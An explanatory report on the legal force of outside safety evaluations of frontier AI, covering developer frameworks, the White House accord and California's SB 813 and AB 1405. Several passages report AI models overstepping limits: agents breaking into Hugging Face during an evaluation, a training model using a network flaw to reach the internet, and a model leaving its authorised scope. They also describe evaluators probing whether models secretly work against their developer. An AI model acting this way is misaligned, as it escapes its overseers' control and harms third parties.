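# Should outside safety certifications of frontier AI systems bind developers or regulators?

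## What would it mean for an outside finding to be binding?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Laws often identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, for example more than 10^26 operations. A model that can write software and answer questions about biology may also help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. Outside bodies have therefore begun to test the models and examine their developers, the companies that train them. These bodies include government organizations, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and private ones, such as METR, which measures how much models can do on their own.

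Outside evaluators report findings, such as whether a model stayed under a danger threshold or whether a company kept to its rules. Developers, legislators and evaluators disagree about whether a fail should stop a release, whether a pass should oblige a regulator to allow it, and whether either result should only inform someone who then decides. The word "binding" covers many arrangements, and the disagreement is hard to follow without distinguishing them.

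### Evaluation, audit, certificate, accreditation, licence

An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, prevent harm. It is comparable to a laboratory test for lead in a toy's paint. The laboratory reports the amount of lead, and somebody has to decide how much is too much.

An audit checks a company's controls and conduct against a standard or the company's own published rules. A familiar example is an accountant checking a firm's books. The standard has to exist before the audit starts, as ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, points out, because otherwise the auditor would not know what information to collect. In AI, "audit" often has a broader meaning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for work in which outside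 experts, with access to confidential material, both check a developer's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against standards.

Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, system or company meets a stated requirement. The organic label on a carton of milk is an example. According to a note in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, such a statement gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. Any force a certificate has must therefore come from elsewhere, usually a contract or a statute. According to ISO, customers or the law require certification in some industries, while in others it only adds credibility.

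Accreditation is official recognition that an evaluator is competent. An authority accredits the toy laboratory by checking that it can measure lead properly, and can later withdraw that accreditation. ACUS's *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), a recommendation from the body that advises US federal agencies on procedure, treats suspension and withdrawal of accreditation as a key sanction against outside assessors who break the rules. Under a New York State bill, a state office would accredit the firms that verify frontier AI developers, and regulations would set out when it may revoke that accreditation.

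A licence to release is a government's permission, and release without it is unlawful. A drug company, for example, may not sell a new medicine until the regulator has approved it. A certificate has the same effect as a licence once a statute forbids release without one. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US Department of Commerce, describes mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing.

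Whether the law should require an evaluation at all is a separate dispute. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) sets the value of a check on false claims against the shortage of standards and the cost to small businesses. But a government could oblige every developer to undergo a test and attach no consequence to the result. It could also leave the test voluntary and attach a large one. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a scheme of the voluntary sort, in which companies choose to go before a government-licensed verifier and gain legal clarity if they do. (Fathom is a nonprofit that campaigns for this model.)

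### The scale of legal effect

A law can give a finding more or less force. In rising order, the possibilities are these:

1. Information only. Anyone may read the finding, and nobody has to do anything about it.
2. A duty to consider. The person who decides must take the finding into account and may then decide either way.
3. A duty to follow the finding or publish reasons. The person who decides may still depart from it, but only in public and with an explanation.
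4. Evidence in court. A judge or jury weighs the finding along with everything else.
5. Rebuttable presumption. The finding counts as correct unless someone proves the contrary.
6. Conclusive effect. The finding settles the matter, and the person whom it binds may not decide otherwise.

A finding is advisory if the law requires the developer or regulator only to consider it or to give reasons for their decision. The developer or regulator still decides, but if something goes wrong, a court may examine any published reasons to determine why the developer went ahead.

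A finding that serves only as evidence in court doesn't have to be obeyed on the day of release. But if a case is later brought, a developer who ignored a fail will have to explain that to a judge, and a developer who passed can cite the result in its defense. Brundage and colleagues count it among the attractions of auditing that companies adopting AI can document in advance that they took reasonable care, while nobody yet knows what standard of care the courts will apply. California's rule that an audit is relevant but not conclusive is an example of this approach.

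A rebuttable presumption puts the burden of proof on whoever disputes the finding, so the finding stands if neither side can show much. The presumption's strength depends on what it takes to rebut it. If any plausible contrary expert is enough, it is hardly stronger than ordinary evidence, but if only overwhelming proof will do, it is close to conclusive.

For conclusive effect in its purest form one can look at Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, a single-author preprint. Its complaint about audits is that they produce reports and not licences. The proposed remedy scores each use of an AI system from 0 to 100 on five dimensions (risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability) and compares the scores with thresholds that the jurisdiction has set for that kind of use. The rule is

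authorise if min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ, and otherwise deny,

where τ stands for the thresholds. One low score is enough for a denial, however good the other four are. In safety-critical uses even the lower end of each score's margin of error must clear the threshold. The resulting certificate is itself the permission to operate. Nobody exercises judgement at the moment of release under such a scheme, but somebody did so earlier, when choosing τ and the tests behind the scores. Conclusive effect moves discretion to the people who write the threshold; it does not get rid of it.

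The scale measures how much legal freedom the decision-maker keeps, not how much the finding affects the decision. If every insurer refused to cover a developer without a clean audit, a report with no legal effect could be more likely to stop a release than one the decision-maker was required by statute to consider.

### Whom does the finding bind?

A fail can bind the developer, who is then barred from releasing the model. It can also bind the regulator, who then has to act, for instance by ordering a halt. A pass can bind the regulator, who may then neither refuse the release nor punish the developer for it. It can also bind a court, which must then accept that the developer was careful. Each of these four effects can be at a different step of the scale, so a legislator who has decided that findings should bind must still decide how binding each effect should be.

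Many proposals attach a weaker consequence to a failed assessment, giving someone the power to act but no duty to use it. Fathom compares three from the early summer of 2026. Under the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, a verifier who finds a model out of compliance notifies the attorneys general, who can ask a court for an order or penalties. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or deter deployment of a model in which outside assessors find unacceptable risk. OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role. On Fathom's account, none of the three makes a fail itself stop the release, because a prosecutor, judge or official must still choose to act.

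Proposals to give passing certifications legal effect have tended to focus on liability in court. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a plan to give companies some legal immunity for possible harms if they prove that they adhere to safety standards. Its examples include California's SB 813, which has since changed. Requiring regulators to accept a passing certification would be a bigger departure from American practice. US agencies let outside bodies assess imported food, medical devices and much else, but ACUS explains that they generally cannot or do not delegate their regulatory authority to those bodies. The agencies rely on the technical assessments in their own enforcement and remain responsible for the outcome.

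Passes and fails also differ in meaning. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a certifier issues a statement only after deciding that the requirement has been shown to be met. The opposite decision is that this has not been shown. A fail can therefore mean either that the test showed the model crosses the threshold or that there was too little evidence to show it stays below. A developer who withheld access and a developer with a dangerous model might both end up without a certificate. Any proposal to make fails binding has to specify whether it covers both cases.

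False passes and false fails also harm different people. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that reliable evaluations remain hard to construct. If passes bind the regulator, a false pass (one that clears an unsafe model) puts the public at risk and leaves the regulator unable to intervene. If fails bind the developer, a false fail keeps a safe product off the market, which harms its maker and would-be users. One can consistently hold that a fail should stop a release while a pass should only inform the regulator, or the reverse.

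### What is the finding about?

Some findings concern a model's capability, meaning how much it could help someone who intends harm if it had no safeguards. Others concern how much of that help still gets through when the safeguards are on. Both bear directly on whether a release is safe. A model that cannot give useful help with a weapon needs no safeguard against that use, so a pass on capability can settle the question for that danger. A fail on capability leaves the question open until someone has tested the safeguards, because a model that can give such help is safe to release only to the extent that its safeguards work.

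Even these findings apply only to the model as it was set up for the test. A system's capabilities depend on the tools, memory and computing budget that the tester gives it, a point that Fathom credits to OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations. If customers later get better tools than the tester had, the finding may describe a weaker system than the one on sale.

Some findings concern compliance. Many developers publish a safety framework, which states which risks they test for and what they will do at each threshold. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reviews that outsiders might do: a compliance review, which establishes whether the company follows its framework, and an adequacy review, which establishes whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, is enough for the risk. A company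 can pass a compliance review with a framework that permits nearly anything, or fail one over a late internal memo that has no bearing on danger. A finding that the company complied therefore shows that a release is safe only if the framework is adequate, which a compliance review does not establish.

Legal force can make that gap worse. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a forum post on New York's frontier AI statute, argues that the statute penalizes developers for breaching their own frameworks and so rewards them for writing frameworks that are easy to follow. The incentive is fairly clear, though the post gives no evidence that any company has acted on it.

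Compliance findings are still useful because an auditor who looks at conduct can catch problems that a model test misses. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging risk from a model test alone, since harm can also come from poor security or from a model used only internally, and a test result means little if the developer swapped the model afterwards. Homewood and colleagues list three possible responses to non-compliance: delay nothing, delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. Their "comprehensive" approach takes the second, so not every breach would hold up a product.

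### One model, two results

Suppose a developer called Alder has finished a model and an accredited laboratory tests it. By law, the model with its safeguards on may give usable help on at most 2 of 100 test requests from people posing as would-be makers of biological weapons. The regulator has a general power to halt releases. We can consider two possible results, one in which the model helps on 9 requests and fails, and one in which it helps on 1 and passes.

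| Legal effect | After the fail | After the pass |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | Alder may release. The regulator may halt the release or do nothing. | Alder may release. The regulator may still halt the release. |
| Duty to consider | Alder may release once it has weighed the result. The regulator must weigh it too, and may then do nothing. | The regulator must weigh the result, and may still halt the release. |
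| Follow or publish reasons | Alder holds the model back, or releases it and publishes its reasons. The regulator acts, or publishes its reasons for not acting. | The regulator lets the release go ahead, or halts it and publishes its reasons. |
| Evidence in court | Alder may release. People who come to harm may use the result against it. | Alder may use the result to argue that it took care. The court may disagree. |
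| Rebuttable presumption | Alder may not release unless it proves that the model meets the threshold after all. | The regulator may halt the release only if it proves that the model misses the threshold. People who sue must overcome the result. |
| Conclusive effect | Alder may not release, and the regulator may not let it. Alder may change the model and ask for a new test. | The regulator may not halt the release or punish Alder over biological misuse. A court must accept that Alder took care on that point. |

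If the model fails, Alder can still lawfully put it on the market in each of the first four rows, unless the regulator uses the power it already had. Only the presumption shifts the burden of proof. If the model passes, the presumption helps Alder less in a negligence suit than one might expect, because the person suing normally has to prove carelessness anyway. It may help Alder much more against the regulator.

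A legislature can choose different rows for a pass and a fail. If a fail is conclusive but the regulator only has to consider a pass, 9 helpful answers block the release, while with 1 helpful answer an official decides and may still refuse. If instead a pass is conclusive and the regulator only has to consider a fail, Alder can release after a fail unless the regulator intervenes, and the regulator cannot block a release after a pass.

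Even a conclusive pass covers only the risks that were tested. The laboratory tested for biological misuse, so the regulator may still halt the release over cyberattacks. A pass also needs a rule for when it expires. Otherwise, if Alder retrains the model a month later or connects it to new tools, the pass would continue to cover a version that nobody has tested. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings carry explicit conditions and lapse automatically when a key condition fails.

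If the laboratory instead checked whether Alder complied with its own framework, and that framework tolerated 20 helpful answers out of 100, the model that gave 9 would pass. The finding would be accurate, but the model would still be well over the legal threshold.

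## Who decides today whether a frontier model is released?

In the Alder example, a statute set the threshold and an accredited laboratory did the testing. OpenAI and Anthropic do both jobs themselves. Each company sets the thresholds in its own safety framework, its staff run the standard tests, and its executives decide whether the results are good enough. Outsiders supply evidence on terms the company has accepted.

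### Sign-off at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two thresholds for each danger. A model at the "High" level makes a known route to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new route to severe harm and needs safeguards even during development.

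Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests on the model and send a report on its capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The panel can ask for deeper testing before it decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the panel recommends release, further tests or changes. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the remaining risk.

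A negative recommendation from the panel is only advice. Management appoints the panel's members and chair and can decide without its participation, so the panel cannot "filibuster" a release. Only the board can overrule the chief executive, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions.

Outside testers take part at OpenAI's invitation. If OpenAI thinks a release needs deeper testing, it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". The Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to ask independent experts to assess the evidence, and it then considers their opinion along with its other information. The US government gives feedback on which risks to track. None of these outsiders has a vote. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but that reasoning need not address any particular outside finding. On the scale of legal effect, outside input is therefore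 information only, or at most something OpenAI has imposed on itself a duty to consider.

When a model reaches Critical capability, the framework's strictest cybersecurity rule requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. An outside body's disagreement at any of these points would have had no formal effect, because OpenAI decides when a model is Critical, writes the standard for the safeguards and judges whether they meet it.

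OpenAI can also change the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting it, now that models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. As with releases, the panel recommends amendments and management decides. Management also controls who does the testing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, OpenAI broke up its preparedness team in August, though OpenAI disputes this account.

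### Sign-off at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any plans for release. They decide after in-house experts have drafted a Risk Report and colleagues have criticised it. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of its released models and some that only its employees use. A release between reports needs its own published analysis if the new model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed.

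Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees that elects some of the company's directors, learn of the decision afterwards. Both must approve the report beforehand only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that rivals' models already create much of the danger and Anthropic's adds little.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the report's conclusions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls the first condition a very high bar. The Trust can ask for a review in other cases, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company.

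Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust getting it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. A critical review can therefore appear after the company has made its decision. Anthropic would like reviewers to finish before the board looks at the report and "may require this later". For now, reviewers' power comes from being able to publish. They may publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, and Anthropic wants their judgement to carry weight with the public and its own staff.

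About once a year, another outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover whether the company's models are safe.

Anthropic's policy used to include a firmer commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", according to its changelog, and this applied whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay only in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level are managing the risk well, it will delay until it manages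 the risk as well as they do. Otherwise it "would strongly consider" a pause. When readers asked for clarity in April, Anthropic (2026) added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, though this does not oblige it to do so.

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that overall danger depends on all developers together. If one stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The strength of this argument depends on what the others would do, and Anthropic concedes that the situation has not yet arisen. The argument also applies only to stopping alone, not to a rule that stops everybody. Anthropic recommends that third parties oversee all frontier developers and determine whose safety arguments are adequate, but it won't commit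 to following its recommendations for the industry on its own.

Under the old pledge, Anthropic itself judged whether its safeguards were adequate, so no outsider had a veto then either. The pledge was a public promise that critics could hold the company to, and the company removed it through its ordinary procedure for amending its policy.

### The place of outside evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a developer's internal safety processes. It says assessors can confirm the developer's work, for instance by rerunning a test on which a model scored just under a dangerous threshold. They can also test the same safety claim by different methods, such as trying to break the safeguards as a criminal would, or supply expertise the developer lacks, which helps most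 in specialised or classified fields. In each case the developer decides when to call in an assessor and how deep the assessment goes.

The Forum represents companies that would lose discretion if outside findings became binding, so its view is unsurprising, but its reasons deserve an answer. Internal teams know their systems better than outside assessors do, few organisations can do this testing, and there are no agreed technical standards, so two assessors' results may not be comparable. These are good reasons against giving the decision to today's evaluators, but weaker reasons for letting developers choose whether to be evaluated at all.

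In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders a larger role. Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with access like that of employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same on 12 September. Two months earlier, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and, as an analysis in the National Law Review sets out, describes four layers of control:

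1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports of the internal team and the outsiders, and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

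Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, carries no penalties, puts no agency in charge and sets up no government certification. It does not specify who counts as independent, how auditors should test, or whether anyone outside the company will see their reports. The third layer is an audit of controls, so it need not include a verdict on any particular model. Suppose the auditor reports that Alder's monitoring misses half of the dangerous requests. Alder's board committee should make sure the company repairs the monitoring, but the accord does not require Alder to do so before its next release. The signatories wrote that it may "make sense to codify" the steps in law over time.

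OpenAI took its first step on 16 November by signing agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings. Depending on the task, the assessors can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

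Apollo has announced its terms in the most detail, and the blogger thezvi quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

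These terms protect Apollo's freedom to criticise, and they go well beyond a developer's summary of tests that nobody else has seen. But they cover access and publication, and do not require OpenAI to delay any release until a report is finished. A four-month assessment starting in mid-November will run until about mid-March, and OpenAI may release models in the meantime.

Critics doubt that the access matches Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. When contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that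 embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also says the arrangements support its commitments under the accord. Thezvi finds that claim plausible but concludes that the arrangements fall short of the September pledge. They could support the accord and still fall short of the pledge, because the accord calls for an independent assessment of controls and does not mention employee-level access.

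### When a developer stops itself

On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, names the model as one the company held back because it needed more time to meet "our safety standards". OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and decided to hold the model back, and it can release the model once it decides that the standard is met.

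The case is evidence that a developer will sometimes act on a bad result without being forced to, even when delay hurts its position against competitors. But the delay came after a summer of public incidents and during a political argument about regulation, so we can infer little from it about how OpenAI would decide in a quieter year.

OpenAI also halted training and evaluation of its own most capable models for 11 days after a model in training used a flaw in a network setting to reach the internet on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November disclosures. The company has since built a control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it describes as unrelated to any safety incident, according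 to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

By the companies' own accounts, none of these delays resulted from an outside evaluator's finding alone. The closest case is the Astra announcement of 7 August, in which OpenAI cited "expert assessments" alongside its internal tests but did not make clear whether the experts came from outside the company. Outside influence can also be hard to see, because if an evaluator privately reports a weakness and the developer fixes it before launch, the public sees only a slightly later launch.

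InfoCom reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed common standards for the whole industry, under which a company must demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes a set level of capability. They do not say who would enforce this. One measure they favour for setting the level is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. A threshold based on perplexity would therefore still depend on the developer's word until someone else could measure it.

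### How a developer could bind itself

A developer can give an outside finding more force without waiting for a statute. For example, Alder could choose to stop a release if its outside laboratory fails the model.

Alder could promise this to the laboratory in a contract. OpenAI's terms with Apollo show that such agreements can restrain a developer, though for now they do so only over what Apollo may publish. But the two parties can amend their contract whenever both agree, and a laboratory that hopes for more work from Alder has a reason to agree. If Alder broke the promise, the laboratory would have to sue. The court might award only damages, without stopping the release, and the laboratory would struggle to prove its loss. A large customer that an unsafe model would harm has more reason to enforce the promise than the laboratory does.

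Alder's board could forbid the chief executive to release a model after a fail. Under OpenAI's framework, by contrast, the chief executive makes the decision and the board may reverse it. But Alder's board could vote to lift the ban as soon as it became expensive. A clause in the company's charter would last longer, especially if an independent trust had to consent to its removal. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but does not need the Trust's consent. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had amended it four times by 8 July. One of those amendments strengthened the policy by giving the Trust its power over outside reviewers, but another vote could take that power away.

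An insurer could refuse to cover harm from any model that Alder released despite a failing result. Alder could still release the model, but would have to pay for any harm itself. The condition would last until the policy came up for renewal, when Alder could look for a less strict insurer or go uninsured. A developer rich enough to pay for its own losses would feel little pressure, and the largest disasters might exceed what any developer or insurer could pay.

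Finally, Alder could sell to governments or large companies that buy only certified models. Alder could not remove this condition alone, since the buyer sets it. But the buyer can waive it, and may want to if the uncertified model is much better than the certified one. If a model failed certification, Alder would lose that buyer's business but could still sell the model to everyone else, unless the buyer's terms covered more than its own purchases.

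## What legal effect do laws in force give an outside evaluation?

A developer cannot change a statute the way it can renegotiate a contract or rewrite its own policy. California, Illinois, New York and the European Union have enacted laws relevant to outside evaluation of AI, although some provisions apply only from 2027 or later. For frontier models, none of these laws lets an outside evaluator stop a release or requires a regulator or court to accept a passing evaluation. The laws differ in whether a developer must obtain an outside finding, what the finding covers, and who may act on it.

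| Law | Must the developer obtain an outside finding? | What is it about? | After a fail | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The model's risks, or the controls a company needs to comply with state law | The developer may release | A court may take the audit into account |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Compliance with the act | The developer may release, and state officials can read the report | No protection for the developer |
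| New York, RAISE Act | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | No, but the Commission may order an evaluation of its own | Compliance, or risks to the EU as a whole | The Commission may demand changes or restrict the model | The Commission may still act |
| EU Code of Practice, for developers that sign it | Yes, with two exceptions | Risks to the EU as a whole | The developer weighs the result and decides | The developer weighs the result and decides |

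### California's voluntary auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a class of evaluators called independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO is an AI auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the methods for doing so.

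An applicant for designation as an independent verification organization (IVO) must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has competent technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, such as for misleading statements in an audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity. Each year an IVO reports to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its governance and funding. The report need not include the IVO's findings about any particular model.

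The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, thinks these criteria are too loose. In its letter to the bill's author, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), the group objects that applicants need no minimum experience, accreditation from a recognised body or independent validation of their methods, yet a state designation will give them credibility with customers and courts. Some of the group's members are companies that IVOs would assess, but the criticism is accurate about the statute, which leaves the agency to decide how demanding the criteria will be.

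SB 813 does not require a developer to engage an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in the state, so a developer that expects to fail can decline to be assessed. A developer that passes doesn't get the state's approval either, because the statute provides that nothing in it amounts to a recommendation or endorsement of any AI system, and the agency must display a similar disclaimer on its website.

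AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, regulates the auditors. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California from 1 January 2029 without registering with the agency. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or take a job in which a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. Its report must include the results, remedies for any deficiencies, the limits of the audit and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer it to the Attorney General. AB 1405 does not sanction a developer for doing badly in an audit.

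A covered audit is one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Under that definition, a laboratory that only measures how often Alder's model helps with biological weapons may not need to register.

California has therefore regulated the people who perform audits without requiring anyone to have one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a staff analysis for a July hearing, explains why. A series of California AI bills had included audit requirements that were removed before enactment. An earlier version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, would have had an outside auditor check every year whether a large developer followed its own safety protocol. The California Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups had complained that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession,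 with neither standard procedures nor rules of conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards, and the two new laws begin to supply them. The Business Software Alliance wanted legislators to decide first which uses of AI need outside verification and only then build a system to provide it. That order avoids creating a profession that nobody needs, but the next time someone proposed a mandatory audit, opponents could again have objected that there was no established profession to perform it.

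### The governor's order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. SB 813 had given the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria for IVOs, and the order moved that deadline up to 1 May 2027.

Published accounts differ on when the auditor registry must open. The note on Mondaq gives 1 May 2027 in its text and 1 December 2027 in its list of deadlines. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives 1 May for the IVO criteria and 1 December for key work on the registry, so December is more likely to be the registry's opening date.

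The order also told state officials to convene experts and recommend changes to the law by 16 November. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the four ideas they had to consider:

- placing an IVO inside each frontier developer to carry out regular audits and evaluations;
- having the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must already file verified to standards that an IVO considers adequate;
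- requiring an emergency shutdown mechanism for frontier models, with an IVO checking continually that it works;
- widening the definition of a reportable safety incident to cover loss of control, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

The shutdown mechanism revived part of SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

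The recommendations Newsom published on 18 November go much further than the September laws. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing through training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It could also cap the use of AI to design more capable AI. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license IVOs and might assign them to developers, so that developers no longer choose who evaluates them. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the current 15 days.

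If the Legislature adopted these proposals, California would require an outside evaluation, but neither account describes a rule under which failing it would by itself stop a release. State officials would gain the power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency if the company refused to contain a dangerous system. They might base that order on an evaluator's report. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and the September laws stand until they pass one.

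### From a liability shield to a piece of evidence

SB 813 gives an audit one legal effect, in a clause that replaced a far stronger one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the bill's March 2025 draft, under which the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if everything the claimant alleges is true. The only exception was intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield", and the committee's staff called it near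 total immunity. The certificate's legal effect would have been close to conclusive. The staff read the draft as protecting companies that used a certified product as well as the company that made it.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the clause at the committee's hearing in April 2025. Under the amended version, dated 1 May, a court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care unless the claimant introduced admissible evidence that the court found contrary to that presumption. Plural's *SB 813* (2025), which tracks the bill, shows that the Senate's appropriations committee held it back on 23 May.

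When the bill returned in January 2026, a new state commission had replaced the Attorney General, and the certifiers were now called IVOs. The bill also seems to have dropped the presumption. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for the floor vote, omits it from a detailed summary of the bill. The cost estimate in the same document still refers to it, but that passage also uses the old name for the certifiers and was probably carried over from the previous year.

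Committee amendments introduced the present wording in July 2026, when it covered audits to a standard that the state had "published". Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its duty to develop standards, and the enacted clause refers to standards "identified" under the law.

In practice, the first of these changes removed most of the protection. The defence in the March draft would have defeated a claimant who could prove that the developer was careless, but under the presumption that claimant could still have won. Once the court accepted contrary evidence, such as expert testimony that the developer's testing was inadequate, the certificate would have been one piece of evidence among others, much as it is under the enacted law.

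Under the enacted clause, the fact that someone performed an audit is relevant, but the clause doesn't mention the result. The note on Mondaq says the clause's exact meaning is unclear but takes it to suggest that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Yet the wording favours neither side, and a claimant could argue that an audit full of warnings shows what Alder knew before the release. The clause also doesn't say that the auditor must be an IVO.

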